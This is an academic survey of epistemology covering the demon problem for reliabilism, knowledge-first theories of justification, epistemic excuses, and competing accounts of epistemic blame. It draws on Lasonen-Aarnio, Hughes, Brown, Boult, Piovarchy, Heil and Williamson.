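Descartes imagined a demon who deceives people about everything around them, and philosophers have used the demon ever since to ask whether anyone knows anything. In the 1980s Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen used it to ask whether the demon's victims are justified in their beliefs. They were arguing against reliabilism, which in its simplest form holds that a belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it.

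In Ballarini's version of the story, Ruth and Dupe have what seem to be exactly the same beliefs, based on experiences, memories and reasoning that neither could tell apart from the other's. But a demon is deceiving Dupe. Ruth's beliefs come from reliable processes and Dupe's do not, so simple reliabilism implies that only Ruth is justified, which most people find very hard to accept.

The same problem arises for any theory that ties justification to truth or knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification* surveys more than a dozen such theories that have appeared since Timothy Williamson published *Knowledge and Its Limits* in 2000. Defenders of these theories often reply that Dupe's beliefs are unjustified but that she is blameless, since she has an excellent excuse. They say we feel that she is doing well because we confuse being blameless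 with being justified.

This reply uses Alston's distinction to defend demanding norms, but the distinction can also be used against the reply. James Pryor and several others object that people who are temporarily insane or incapacitated can be blameless too, and Dupe does not belong with them. Suppose the demon has a second victim, who has the same experiences as Dupe, but a drug makes him draw wild conclusions from them. Both have false beliefs, and neither is to blame. Calling them both blameless leaves out the fact that Dupe has handled her evidence well and he has not.

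Defenders can answer that the second victim is exempt from blame, while Dupe has an excuse. They can also say that excuses vary widely, so differences between Dupe and other blameless people prove little. Daniel Greco calls this the "Anna Karenina Response": justified beliefs are all alike, but each merely excused belief is excused in its own way.

The answer is only partly successful. On Littlejohn's account of excuses, an excused person has used her rational capacities well. Dupe therefore has something in her favour besides blamelessness, since she is blameless because she thought well. Anyone who denies that her beliefs are justified must still explain what thinking well consists in. Ballarini also doubts the answer. She considers three ways of separating justification from blamelessness in ethics and argues that none of them easily explains away our intuitions about Dupe when applied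 to belief.

### Rationality as good dispositions

Lasonen-Aarnio explains what Dupe does well in terms of her dispositions, the ways she tends to form, keep and revise beliefs. On this account, a belief is reasonable if it comes from dispositions that are among the best available for gaining knowledge. To assess a disposition, you assign a value to each attitude it would produce across a range of relevant cases. Knowledge has the highest value and false belief the lowest, with suspended judgement and merely true belief in between. You then compare the disposition's overall score with those of the other dispositions a human being could exercise in that situation.

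For illustration, suppose that knowledge scores 1, a false belief −1 and suspended judgement 0, and that the scores add up. Imagine that 100 gangs each steal a famous painting from its usual place and notice nothing odd, but one of the paintings is a replica. Believing that the painting is genuine scores 99 − 1 = 98 across these cases, while suspending judgement scores 0. So believing is reasonable, even for the gang with the replica. Believing only when the painting is genuine would score 99, but nobody can do that if the replica is good enough.

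Suppose 100 pilots do the same kind of arithmetic as Amelia and get the same warning, and 60 of them have reached a false conclusion. Sticking to the conclusion scores 40 − 60 = −20, so it is better to suspend judgement. Amelia is one of the lucky 40, but that does not make ignoring the warning a good disposition. The results depend on the values. If a false belief scored −100, even the thieves would do better to suspend judgement. Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that false beliefs are not bad enough to make it best never to believe anything.

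A person can have good dispositions and still fail, or succeed without them. She illustrates both points with borrowers who have promised to return a book. One keeps the book safe and checks the cover before returning it, but hands over the wrong book because a trickster has swapped the covers. Another has forgotten which book he borrowed, but happens to pick the right one at random from a shelf full of other people's books.

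Sometimes only a bad disposition will succeed. Dupe could form true beliefs about her surroundings only by reasoning badly, for example by dismissing what she sees on a whim. The thieves are in a similar position. Lasonen-Aarnio argues that the same can happen with the norm of fitting your beliefs to your evidence. People cannot always tell what their evidence is, so even someone with the best dispositions available will sometimes break that norm.

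On this account, Dupe has more than the excuse that a jet-lagged or drugged person may have. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks she deserves praise for many of her beliefs, even though they break the knowledge norm. The demon stops her good dispositions from producing knowledge but does not make them any worse, just as sugar in a sealed jar is still soluble. It is hard, however, to say which cases are relevant to judging those dispositions. If Dupe has been deceived all her life, it is not obvious why they should be judged by how they would perform in Ruth's world. Without an independent reason for choosing that world, the account assumes that Dupe is doing well instead of explaining why. Lasonen (2026) gives the most recent version of the account in *The Good, the Bad, and the Feasible* and applies it to both the demon and higher-order evidence.

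As Hughes explains, Lasonen-Aarnio uses the account to separate two ways of evaluating a belief, by whether it conforms to a norm and by the dispositions behind it. If Amelia sticks to her conclusion, she does well by the first measure, because her evidence about the fuel supports it. She does badly by the second, because people who ignore such warnings often ignore accurate ones. Both evaluations are legitimate and they conflict, but Lasonen-Aarnio does not infer that Amelia is subject to two conflicting requirements.

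Lasonen-Aarnio also doubts there is any requirement to be reasonable. A sceptic who suspends judgement about almost everything never breaks the knowledge norm, which forbids only beliefs, but he constantly passes up knowledge he could easily have. She thinks he may be to blame for this even though he has done nothing forbidden. She therefore rejects the assumption that people can be epistemically to blame only for attitudes that violate a norm.

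If she is right, the thieves face no dilemma. A thief who believed that the painting was genuine would break the knowledge norm but deserve praise for his thinking, while one who suspended judgement would break no norm but be open to criticism.

Hughes also explains rationality through dispositions that tend to yield knowledge, but he thinks people are required to exercise them. He argues that a norm of doing something typically comes with a norm of being the kind of person who does it. He objects to theories that contain only the knowledge norm because they imply that nothing has gone wrong when a thief suspends judgement for no reason. Lasonen-Aarnio can avoid this objection because she agrees that something has gone wrong. They disagree only about whether the thief has also broken a norm, so Hughes's case for a dilemma depends on his claim that one norm generates the other.

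### Rationality without a knowledge norm

Juan Comesaña treats rationality as the basic epistemic standing and does not explain it in terms of knowledge. In *Being Rational and Being Right* (2020), he argues that what a person experiences can be part of her evidence even if it is false, as long as she has no evidence that undermines the experience. If it looks to Dupe as though there is a tree in front of her, her evidence includes the proposition that there is one, just as Ruth's does. Dupe is therefore as rational as Ruth, and we need not ask how her dispositions would perform elsewhere. Hughes lists Cohen and Comesaña among the opponents of epistemic dilemmas.

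Hughes poses two questions for anyone who accepts the rationality norm but not the knowledge norm. If there is nothing wrong with believing what you do not know, why is a belief rational only when it comes from a disposition that tends to yield knowledge? And why be rational at all? Comesaña can dismiss the first question, because he does not explain rationality that way. The second still needs an answer, but Hughes may be no better placed, since someone could equally ask him why people should believe only what they know.

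Simion, Christoph Kelp and Harmen Ghijsen have a view that would answer both questions. It depends on a distinction they take from Conor McHugh between evaluative norms, which are standards for being a good thing of some kind, and prescriptive norms, which are rules about what to do. A good summer's day is a sunny one, but nobody has a duty to make it sunny. An office might also have a pointless rule that staff must scoop the coffee with a red spoon and a blue spoon in turn. Someone who used only the blue spoon would break the rule without making the coffee any worse.

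On their view, a belief is good only if it is knowledge, but nobody is required to believe only what she knows. People are required to be rational, because the main function of prescriptive norms is to encourage useful conduct, and being rational is the best way to get good beliefs. The thieves therefore ought to believe that they have a Brueghel. Their belief is bad, but they have violated no requirement and need no excuse.

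Hughes replies that when people have the power to meet a standard of goodness, they generally ought to meet it. If a good knife is a sharp knife, then a knife-maker ought to make her knives sharp. McHugh had pointed out that the Louvre is a good museum but nobody was ever required to create it. Hughes answers that if you are creating a museum, you ought to create a good one. Likewise, if you form a belief, it ought to be knowledge.

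The principle is plausible when the knife-maker can test the blade. A closer parallel to the thieves is a knife-maker whose steel passes every test and then goes blunt after a week. She has made a bad knife, but it is much less obvious that she did something she ought not to have done. To apply the principle to the thieves, Hughes has to assume that such hidden defects make no difference to what people ought to do, which his opponents deny.

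His second objection is that a norm can apply to creatures it does not influence. He describes a community of people so stubborn that criticism never changes how they think, and says that they still ought to be rational. He says the same of octopuses and lobsters, which need knowledge to find their way around but do not respond to being called irrational. The stubborn people are the stronger example, because many epistemologists already think that epistemic requirements apply only to humans. They can say that a lobster's cognition works well or badly without saying that the lobster ought to do anything. Hughes notes that, on that view, a lobster could still face a conflict between two standards of goodness. But that would not be a conflict between requirements, and it would not support the claim that the thieves are in one.

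His third objection is the most damaging. Acting successfully usually depends on knowledge, so one could argue in the same way that success is the standard of goodness and the knowledge norm is a requirement whose function is to promote it. One could also treat rationality as the standard and something like "take anti-bias training" as the requirement. An appeal to function therefore does not settle which norms are requirements. It is still coherent to hold that the thieves have a bad belief but have violated no requirement, but that view needs a better argument.

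### Two senses of "ought"

Littlejohn proposes that the two norms involve different senses of "ought", which lets both remain requirements. Hughes compares this to saying, without contradiction, that someone can buy a house in Hampstead, because no law forbids it, and that he can't, because he doesn't have the money.

The proposal has a logical advantage over dilemmism that gives up agglomeration. If two requirements in the same sense of "ought" never conflict, agglomeration is safe within each sense, and the proposal doesn't need a weaker rule to replace it.

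Hughes thinks that labelling the two senses does not remove the conflict. Sartre's student would still be in a dilemma if we said that he ought, in a family sense, to stay with his mother and ought, in a patriotic sense, to go and fight. Or suppose that a game requires players to wear a hat on Mondays and forbids hats on even-numbered dates. A player cannot follow both rules on Monday the 2nd, and learning that each rule has its own "ought" would not help her. Hughes is not sure that Littlejohn would disagree, because Littlejohn suggests at one point that a dilemmist could accept the two senses.

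Both rules in the hat game settle what the player should wear, so giving them different labels does not reconcile them. But the two senses of "ought" may do different jobs. According to *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), the objective "ought" picks out the best decision, the one an ideal observer would advise. The rational "ought" picks out the most sensible decision on the available evidence, and departing from it indicates a failure within the person. An art expert who knew about the police operation would advise the thieves not to believe that they have a Brueghel, but she could consistently add that they had reasoned well.

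Separating the senses therefore explains why a thief who suspends judgement shows a fault in his thinking, while one who believes the painting is genuine does not. But the thieves still cannot meet both requirements. If both requirements have authority, every attitude open to the thieves violates a norm, which is enough for a dilemma.

The proposal also does not easily extend to the other cases. If Christensen is right, both norms that apply to the pilot are standards for reasoning well, so they seem to involve the same "ought". The neurologist's trouble comes from the single norm of following her evidence, so there is no second norm to separate it from.

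## What it is to blame someone for a belief

Whether the thieves are blameless depends on what blaming them would mean. Nobody fines people for believing something on poor evidence, and hardly anyone expects an apology for it. Blaming someone for a belief is rare if it means resenting her, but it happens every day if it means only thinking less of her as a source of information. Some people who seem blameless are blamed in this second sense.

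Most philosophers who write about blame agree that it goes beyond giving someone a bad mark. Pamela Hieronymi writes that it has a "depth, force or sting" that mere grading lacks. Boult (2021), in *Epistemic Blame*, says that a blamer is in some way engaged by the failing she has noticed. A person who observes with pleasure that her rival has reasoned badly is only making a judgement.

Boult also distinguishes epistemic blame from moral blame for beliefs. Tara is fed up with the world and comes to believe that there is no point in respecting other people's feelings. When her sister blames her for this belief, the blame is at least partly moral. Max looks into Prince Harry's love life by reading only unreliable tabloids. His colleague Susan may blame him for that, although he has done nothing immoral. Philosophers disagree about what Susan is doing when she blames him.

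### Blame as frustrated desire

Until recently, the usual answer was that blaming someone for a belief means feeling resentment or indignation toward them. But most bad beliefs provoke little feeling in other people. The philosopher David Lewis admitted that he had once held three inconsistent beliefs: that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Smartt (2023), in *Scepticism about epistemic blame*, reports feeling hardly anything about this.

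In *What is epistemic blame?*, Brown (2018) gives an account that allows for anger but does not require it. Her main example is Laurence BonJour's character Maud, whose reliable clairvoyance leads her to believe that the President is in New York. But the television is showing what look like live pictures of him in Washington, and she has plenty of evidence that clairvoyance is impossible. She understands this evidence and dismisses it. Her friends might well get angry and ask how she can be so stupid. But they would not punish her, and it would be odd for her to feel guilty or apologise.

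Brown adapts George Sher's account of moral blame. On her version, someone who blames Maud believes Maud has believed badly, wishes she had not, and has the dispositions to feel and act that this belief and desire normally produce. "Believing badly" means violating an epistemic norm without an excuse. The desire explains why the dispositions belong together, since people with frustrated desires tend to feel bad, to say what they wanted and to settle for something within reach. Maud's friends cannot change how she treated the evidence in the past, so they rebuke her to make her appreciate that evidence now.

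This also explains why blame for beliefs is usually milder than moral blame. A person who acts badly has often wronged somebody, who may resent it and want compensation. Maud has wronged nobody. Some cases are mixed. If a developer believes, against the evidence, that the cladding on a tower block is safe, and the block burns, the residents can blame him both morally and epistemically.

It is less clear that blame always involves the desire. A politician may blame an opponent for believing, against the evidence, that voters will support a tax increase, and yet be delighted that he believes it. Brown answers that in such cases the blamer either has a weak form of the desire, which other desires outweigh, or is only pretending to blame. A weak desire is hard to rule out, but a politician who sincerely thinks his opponent should have read the polls does not seem to be pretending.

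### Blame as training

In *Scepticism About Epistemic Blame Scepticism*, Piovarchy (2025) starts instead from the purpose of blame and defends an account based on Manuel Vargas's theory of moral blame. On this account, to blame someone is to judge her blameworthy and so be disposed to react with disappointment, frustration or a kind of anger that does not aim at retribution. People dislike these reactions, so at first they follow epistemic norms to avoid them. Over time they internalise the norms and respond to evidence without the pressure. The practice is worth having because communities need people who think well and can pass on reliable information.

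Brown objects to purely instrumental accounts of blame. It would be unfair to scapegoat an engineer for a fallacy he did not commit, even if this made other engineers more careful. Piovarchy avoids the objection by separating the reasons for having a practice from the reasons for applying it to a particular person. A state may punish criminals to deter crime, but a court should punish someone only for breaking the law. Similarly, a thinker deserves epistemic blame only if she had the capacity to believe the right thing for the right reasons.

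One of Brown's own examples supports this condition. Two people fall for the same fallacy. One has the training and intelligence to spot it, while the other has no training and cannot see the mistake. An angry rebuke would be fair to the trained reasoner but unfair to the untrained one. It would be unfair to her even if it destroyed her confidence and she then made fewer mistakes because she left difficult reasoning to others.

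### Blame and trust

People often respond to someone's bad thinking by trusting them less, without anger or rebuke. Heil (2025), in *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures*, describes a man, Stephen, who tells his colleague Amari that he consults a fortune-teller before buying shares. She tells him this is a terrible method, but he is unmoved, and she decides not to trust his financial advice in future.

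For Boult, this can be a typical case of epistemic blame. He adapts T. M. Scanlon's view that blaming someone means changing one's relationship with her in response to what she has done. Boult argues that people have epistemic relationships, which consist of intentions and expectations about how they will think and share information. When these relationships go well, people expect each other to be reliable and intend to take each other's word unless they have good reason not to. To judge Stephen blameworthy is to judge that he has impaired such a relationship by falling short of its standards. Amari blames him if she changes her intentions or expectations in a way that fits this judgement, usually by trusting him less.

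The best argument for this account is that it explains how blame can be free of anger and still be more than a negative evaluation. Amari will treat Stephen differently from now on, but she need not resent him. Critics of Scanlon complain that his account of moral blame leaves out the blame itself because it doesn't require resentment. That is less of a problem for Boult, because resentment seems out of place as a response to most bad beliefs.

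Kauppinen, in *Epistemic Norms and Epistemic Accountability*, agrees that lowered trust is the characteristic response to an epistemic failing, but he does not call it blame. He defines a norm as epistemic if and only if violating it makes it appropriate, other things being equal, to hold the violator accountable by reducing epistemic trust in her, unless she has an epistemic excuse or exemption. Reducing epistemic trust means giving her beliefs less credence, being less willing to inquire with her, and having less confidence in her. For example, Sam announces in the pub that Russia will attack Ukraine with full force before winter ends, but he has no evidence beyond what everyone there already knows. Nothing is at stake in the conversation, so nobody has reason to resent him, but his friends can reasonably discount his next prediction.

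Kauppinen thinks this holds Sam accountable because it works rather like a sanction. People want others to take their word seriously, so someone who notices he is losing credibility has a motive to be more careful.

### The mother and the email scam

Daniel Greco describes a case that tests these accounts. Suppose his ageing mother sends a lot of money to someone who emails her claiming to be a Nigerian prince and promising to repay her a hundredfold. If she is senile, Greco probably won't blame her for believing the story. But when she next says that she has found a promising investment, he will be less inclined to trust her and more inclined to check. Smartt adds other examples, including a four-year-old, someone who grew up in a cult and someone who has unknowingly drunk drugged coffee. It makes sense to trust all of them less, but not to blame them. If lowering trust in response to an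 epistemic failing is a way of blaming, then people who trust less in these cases are blaming someone who isn't at fault.

Boult (2024) replies in *Epistemic Blame as Relationship Modification* that lowering trust counts as blame only if it reflects a judgement that the person has impaired the relationship. In a good epistemic relationship, people expect each other to avoid epistemic failings unless they have a legitimate excuse. The mother has met that expectation, so her son is being prudent, rather than blaming her, when he trusts her less.

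Boult distinguishes a blamer from a prudent son, even though the two might behave in exactly the same way. He argues that blame is a response to what Scanlon calls the meaning of a person's conduct, which is what it shows about how she regards her relations with others. The mother's mistake does not show any disregard for people who rely on her. Boult adds that excused failings often have a limited external cause and so give less reason for distrust on other matters. But he recognises that someone with a permanent impairment may be just as unreliable as a blameworthy person, and in such cases he relies on meaning to tell them apart.

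Sebastian Schmidt suggests that the son may treat his mother as less reliable without trusting her less. Heil objects that trust is reliance plus something else, so anyone who relies on her less also trusts her less. Schmidt also holds that blame responds to a person's character. This idea is more promising, because the mother's mistake comes from senility rather than a vice such as dogmatism.

Heil doubts that either meaning or character separates blameworthy people from excused ones. In one of his examples, someone drops a stack of newspapers, checks the lottery results in the wrong one, and so is mistaken about which numbers won today. Heil thinks she is to blame, although the slip reveals nothing about her character or her regard for others. In another, Alfred discovers on his first day at a soup kitchen that crowds fill him with overwhelming panic. The panic makes him distrustful, so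 he often does not believe the guests when they tell him what they need. His mistakes reveal an unfounded distrust of others, but Heil thinks the panic excuses him. Alfred is the more convincing example, because many people would not blame the newspaper reader. Piovarchy, in *Epistemic Blame isn't Relationship Modification*, also argues that Boult's account cannot distinguish blameworthy people from excused ones.

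Even if Boult's reply works, it makes his account less informative. Once the expectations include the words "unless they have a legitimate excuse", we cannot use them to explain what makes an excuse legitimate. The account gives the right verdict about the mother only because her son has already decided that she is excused. We would need a separate theory of excuses to determine whether the pilot or the neurologist has one.

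The mother's case is less of a problem for Kauppinen, who never said that lowered trust was blame. He thinks it is fair to put very little trust in someone who acquired bad habits of thought in a bizarre, isolated community, even if she is not to blame for them. If someone is wholly exempt, he suggests that others should stop keeping score of her credibility. The son does not quite do either. He still keeps track of his mother's reliability, since he checks her investments, but it would be strange to say that he is holding her accountable.

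Heil's own explanation is that lowered trust is a preventive measure. German criminal law responds to unlawful conduct with punishments, which require culpability, and with non-punitive measures, which do not, because their main purpose is to prevent further offences. If a man assaults people because of hallucinations and is likely to do it again, a court can commit him to a psychiatric hospital. It can take away a driving licence because of a medical condition or illegal street racing, and it can also punish the racer. These measures are unpleasant, but they have to be proportionate to the danger and end when it does, and some also aim at rehabilitation.

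Lowered trust fits this model well. The son trusts his mother less because he expects her to make similar mistakes, whether or not she is at fault. Stephen is at fault, so Amari may both blame him and trust him less, just as a court may both fine the racer and take his licence. An isolated mistake by a careful person does not call for lower trust. Trust should also recover when the danger passes. In an example Heil takes from Boult, Barney is driving through an area full of convincing fake barns. While he is there, other people should be wary of what he says about barns, but they can trust him again once he leaves.

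Amari and the son may just be responding to evidence about who is reliable, as someone who learns that a thermometer is faulty stops relying on it without needing a preventive purpose. This simpler explanation may be enough, though Heil can say that protecting the community explains why people react more strongly to false beliefs about public health than to a false belief about an advert for office supplies. On either explanation, lowered trust can accompany blame without being part of it, so Boult needs some other change in the relationship to be central to blame.

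### Whether there is any epistemic blame

Smartt thinks that there is no distinctively epistemic kind of blame. He first argues that such blame would be redundant, drawing on Sinan Dogramaci's account of why people evaluate each other's beliefs. If I call Amy's belief that the berries are poisonous rational, I signal that others can rely on her about berries. If I call it irrational, I warn others not to rely on her and put pressure on her to do better. Ordinary evaluation therefore already guides trust and encourages people to follow norms, which is what Boult says blame does.

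Smartt's second argument is that no account plausibly explains blame's force. Strong emotions and desires could supply that force, but people rarely have them about purely epistemic failings. When they do, as with a politician who spreads misinformation about election fraud, something besides the bad reasoning seems to explain the reaction. Weak desires are not enough, since a person can call Caligula immoral and mildly wish he had lived a better life without blaming him. Smartt adds that Brown's view would also imply a special "prudential blame" for a friend who never saves for retirement and keeps taking on debt, which he finds implausible.

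Piovarchy answers the first argument that moral evaluations also put pressure on people, and this does not make moral blame redundant. Evaluation and blame can also occur separately. I can call someone irrational and still rely on him, or blame him and tell nobody. It also makes sense to say that a man believed badly and that I won't rely on him again, but that I don't blame him. Greco's attitude to his mother is much like this, and if blame were only evaluation, it would be hard to see what he was withholding from her.

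Piovarchy answers the second argument by saying that people blame only when they care. Someone disenchanted with politics may feel nothing about the latest scandal, though the politicians involved are blameworthy. Similarly, the lack of anger about Lewis's beliefs may show only that nobody cares where he thought Nassau Street ran. Piovarchy also denies that every set of standards has its own kind of blame. Blame upholds norms with real authority, and he argues that moral and epistemic norms have this authority because communities depend on them, while rules about office furniture lack it.

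This leaves Smartt's second argument with some force. If people care about bad beliefs mainly when someone might get hurt, a sceptic can say that their blame was moral all along. Benjamin Matheson and Per-Erik Milam argue this way against all non-moral blame, claiming that blame seems less warranted once we remove the moral features of a case. Piovarchy imagines philosophers who believe only in non-moral blame running the same test in reverse. They would remove the hasty reasoning from a murder and report that blame no longer seemed especially warranted. He thinks trading such intuitions will lead to a stalemate.

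Smartt's scepticism is a problem for anyone who defends a demanding norm by saying that people can break it blamelessly. If there is no epistemic blame, he says, it is puzzling what they are excused from. Hughes would then have to describe the thieves differently, but he could keep the dilemma, since he could still say that they broke the knowledge norm and thought well. Lasonen-Aarnio's distinction between assessing a belief and assessing the dispositions behind it does not require a special kind of blame.

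### Control over belief

An older worry is that people cannot be blamed for their beliefs because they do not choose them. Levy (2007) argues that this lack of control typically excuses them. Rettler (2018), in *In defense of doxastic blame*, accepts that people cannot believe things just by intending to, but denies that blame requires such direct control. She thinks blame requires being sensitive to reasons and able to appreciate them, but that this is not enough. The person must also be able to decide to reflect in a way that improves their beliefs, and Rettler holds that anyone who can do this has the control that blame requires. For example, Stephen cannot give up his faith in the fortune-teller at will, but he may be able to compare her predictions with what happened to his shares.

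Kauppinen answers that lack of control can be a moral excuse without being an epistemic one. Suppose a reliable friend tells a man that his drinks are very weak, and he drives home without realising that he is over the limit. It may be unfair to resent him, but he should still pay the fine. Similarly, it need not be unfair to trust someone less for beliefs she cannot help, because doing so does not imply that she has ill will. In *From Doxastic Blame to Doxastic Shame*, Hazlett responds to the puzzle by arguing that it is sometimes fitting to be ashamed of a belief.

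This sort of control does not help the neurologist comply. She can decide to reflect, and her reflection will affect what she believes, but any attitude it leads her to will violate some norm.

### Blame for an unavoidable violation

On Brown's account, blaming the neurologist requires believing that she has no excuse. The account does not settle whether being unable to comply is an excuse, but the example of the two reasoners suggests that it is. The desire is also odd in her case, because a colleague who wishes that she had complied with every norm is wishing for something impossible in her situation. He could sensibly wish that she had refused to wear the device, but then he would be blaming her for getting into the dilemma and not for what she believed once she was in it.

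Piovarchy can excuse her more directly, because she lacked the capacity to comply and disapproval could not give it to her. The pilot's case is less simple. If Christensen is right that suspending judgement is her least irrational option, and she can do so, others could fairly blame her for carrying on out of pride, but not just for violating some norm or other.

Boult asks what people can legitimately expect of each other. It would be strange to expect the neurologist to do what nobody in her position could do. The thieves showed disregard for the church, but they followed excellent evidence, so they showed no disregard for anyone who might rely on their word.

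For Kauppinen, an epistemic excuse shows that someone is trustworthy despite violating a norm, not that the violation was unavoidable. A student has such an excuse if a famous logic professor misleads them into accepting a faulty pattern of inference. The thieves have one too, as does the neurologist if she otherwise thinks well. Like her, the paranoid man who cannot help seeing a conspiracy everywhere is unable to comply, but he has no excuse because his mistakes reflect the way he usually thinks.

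On Heil's account, other people should trust her less only where she is likely to go wrong again. They should not take her word about state S while the device is running, but they can trust her once it is off. Neither response implies that she was at fault. She may still be mistaken, irrational or unreliable, but if Smartt is right, there is no further question about whether she is epistemically to blame.

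## Excuses for reasonable beliefs that break a norm

Williamson, Littlejohn and Sutton hold that only knowledge meets the norm of belief, and therefore that only knowledge is justified. On their view, the thieves do something wrong when they believe they have a Brueghel, but they have an excellent excuse.

Heil (2022), in *Finding Excuses for J=K*, illustrates the view that justification is knowledge ("J=K") with a case much like the one in Italy. A museum hears of a planned robbery and replaces a piece of Victorian jewellery with a perfect copy. Mary visits while the copy is on display, and Mark visits a few days later, when the original is back. Both believe the piece they see is Victorian. On this view, Mark's belief is justified because he knows the piece is Victorian. Mary looked just as carefully, but her belief is false, so she has at most an excuse.

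If rationality only provides an excuse and is not a further requirement, the thieves face no dilemma, because they could suspend judgement without breaking any norm. Defenders of this view therefore need an account of excuses that explains what is good about the thieves' thinking without turning it into a second norm.

### Williamson's three norms

Williamson thinks that every ordinary norm, such as keeping your promises, brings two others with it. He calls the ordinary norm the primary norm. The secondary norm is to be disposed to comply with the primary one, that is, to be the sort of person who keeps promises. The tertiary norm is to do what someone with that disposition would do in your situation. These two norms matter because people who follow them are more likely to keep their promises. Someone who complies with the primary norm is justified, while someone who breaks it but complies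 with the tertiary norm has an excuse.

For belief, the primary norm is the knowledge norm, and the thieves break it. Suppose the boss is careful, while his driver believes most of what he reads online. Then the boss complies with the secondary norm, because he is disposed to believe only what he knows, and the driver does not. But anyone with that disposition who had taken the picture from the frame where the Brueghel always hung would think he had a Brueghel. The boss and the driver both believe what such a person would believe, so they both comply with the tertiary norm and have the same excuse.

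A person can therefore break a norm blamelessly, or comply with one and still be blameworthy. In an example of blameless wrongdoing from Brown (2016), *Blame and wrongdoing*, a woman promises to collect a friend but goes to the wrong airport because the friend misinformed her. George's call to Anna is a case of blameworthy rightdoing, since he meant to call late and called on time only because his watch was wrong. The thieves' belief is an epistemic example of blameless wrongdoing. Amelia's belief is an example of blameworthy rightdoing if she clings to her correct conclusion out of pride and still knows that it is true.

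Philosophers disagree about whether people like George are justified. Littlejohn says that conforming to the norm is enough. The legal philosopher John Gardner thinks that a person is justified only if there was a good reason for what she did and she did it for that reason. An old English criminal case gives Gardner some support. A man named Dadson shot someone who had committed a felony, but Dadson did not know about the felony when he fired, and the court held that the shooting was not justified. Gardner's condition makes no difference to the thieves, because they have not conformed to the norm. But it does matter for a thief who suspends judgement on a whim, since he does what the knowledge norm requires without having any reason to.

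### Why reasonable mistakes excuse

Littlejohn regards reasonableness as a crucial part of some standard excuses. He can therefore agree that the thieves are rational and that their rationality matters, while denying that it makes their belief right.

Alvarez and Littlejohn (2017), in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, apply the same idea to action. If someone has mixed arsenic into the sugar and you unknowingly spoon it into a guest's tea, you have a good excuse, but you still ought not to have done it. Some philosophers would say instead that what you ought to do depends on what your evidence supports. On their view, you did nothing wrong, and your ignorance justified your action rather than excusing it. Alvarez and Littlejohn assume that obligations do not depend on your evidence in this way. If they are right, and belief works similarly, the thieves' excellent evidence does not change what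 the knowledge norm requires of them.

Alvarez and Littlejohn think that some ignorance does not excuse. They imagine an employer, Ayn, who knows how much she demands of her workers and what it does to them, but does not see that it is wrong. She may have reasoned carefully from the moral beliefs she started with. Michael Zimmerman would say that she is to blame for her conduct only if she is to blame for her ignorance. Alvarez and Littlejohn reply that blame depends on how she responds to the things that make her conduct wrong, such as the harm to her workers, and not on whether she thinks it is wrong.

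It is unclear how far this asymmetry extends to belief. The thieves are ignorant of a fact about a painting, whereas the villager who predicts harvests from tea leaves does not know what counts as good evidence, which is more like ignorance of a norm. If ignorance of epistemic norms excused as little as Ayn's ignorance does, he would be to blame for his predictions, which seems harsh. But the villager, unlike Ayn, does not disregard anyone whose interests ought to move him. A defender of the asymmetry could also say that he is exempt on this subject because nobody taught him how to judge evidence.

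### Pardon and credit

Mikkel Gerken complained in 2011 that the appeal to excuses is ad hoc. Without an independent account of excuses, a philosopher could defend almost any norm by saying that everyone who seems to be a counterexample has an excuse. Williamson's three norms are a reasonable answer, since they apply to promises as well as beliefs and he did not have to invent a special kind of excuse for believers.

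Cohen and Comesaña object instead that a thoroughly deceived but careful thinker deserves credit for her beliefs, while an excuse only pardons her. Williamson grants that she follows "exactly the same cognitive instincts" as someone who knows. He can also give her credit for complying with the secondary norm, though he denies that this makes her beliefs justified.

Williamson argues in *Ambiguous Rationality* that "rational" has two senses. A belief can be rational because the evidence supports it, or because someone generally disposed to fit her beliefs to the evidence would hold it in the circumstances. According to Brown, Williamson holds that only truths can be evidence and that people ought to believe only what their evidence entails. Since truths never entail a falsehood, the thieves' false belief does not fit their evidence by this strict standard, and they are rational only in the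 second sense.

Williamson uses an example to argue that being rational in that sense, by complying with the tertiary norm, is not enough to justify a belief. Connie is disposed never to believe contradictions, but a device scrambles her working memory and she comes to believe that 179 both is and is not prime. Because she has the disposition, whatever she does is something that a person with the disposition would do. She therefore complies with the tertiary norm, but nobody thinks that her belief is justified.

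Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, replies that the critics have a different norm in mind, to *manifest* a good disposition. A fragile glass does not manifest its fragility while wrapped in thick packaging, and Connie does not manifest her aversion to contradictions while the device is running. The thieves, however, do manifest a good disposition when they form their belief. This does not prove that the belief is justified, nor does Dykstra claim that it does, but it removes Williamson's reason for saying that it isn't. Connie's case is also awkward for Williamson's account, which gives her the same excuse as the thieves even though they have thought well and she has not.

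### Excuses for careless believers

Brown made a similar objection in her book *Fallibilism* (2018), using an example with no memory-scrambling device. Anna and Bertrand have each promised to collect their grandmother from the airport, and both are generally careful about what they believe. Anna has driven the route many times and never known it to take more than an hour. She allows an hour and a half, but a pile-up brings the town to a standstill. Bertrand, who hardly ever drives there, is flirting with a colleague at an office party and persuades himself that half an hour will be enough, which it would not be even in normal traffic. Only Anna seems to have an excuse, but Williamson's account also excuses Bertrand, because he has the right general disposition and so what he does at the party is something a person with that disposition would do. Williamson saw this difficulty himself and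 admits that even the best of us can have a "blip".

Heil repairs the account by replacing the general disposition with many narrower ones. People gain knowledge in different ways, such as looking, deduction and generalizing from long experience. To be excused, someone must form her belief in one of these ways and do what a person gaining knowledge that way would do. Anna is excused because she generalizes from dozens of journeys, but Bertrand is not, since he relies on wishful thinking, which is not a way of gaining knowledge.

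Heil describes a brilliant mathematician who is gullible, short-sighted and bad at acquiring any other sort of knowledge to show that general dispositions are irrelevant to whether someone has an excuse. When a colleague interrupts him during a proof, the mathematician mixes up two variables without noticing and ends up believing a false theorem. He has an excuse even though he is not generally disposed to believe only what he knows. Similarly, the thieves' driver has an excuse because his trust in websites has nothing to do with how he formed his belief about the painting.

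The repair works only if there is a principled way to describe how a person formed a belief. Heil suggests that a way of forming beliefs counts if it yields knowledge in normal conditions. But we can describe the mathematician's method as deduction, which normally yields knowledge, or as deduction after losing track of his variables, which normally does not. Similarly, we can describe Bertrand's method as estimating a journey time, which people often do well, or as estimating it by wishful thinking. To get the intended verdicts, we have to describe the mathematician's method broadly and Bertrand's narrowly. It is hard to justify that choice without first deciding who deserves an excuse.

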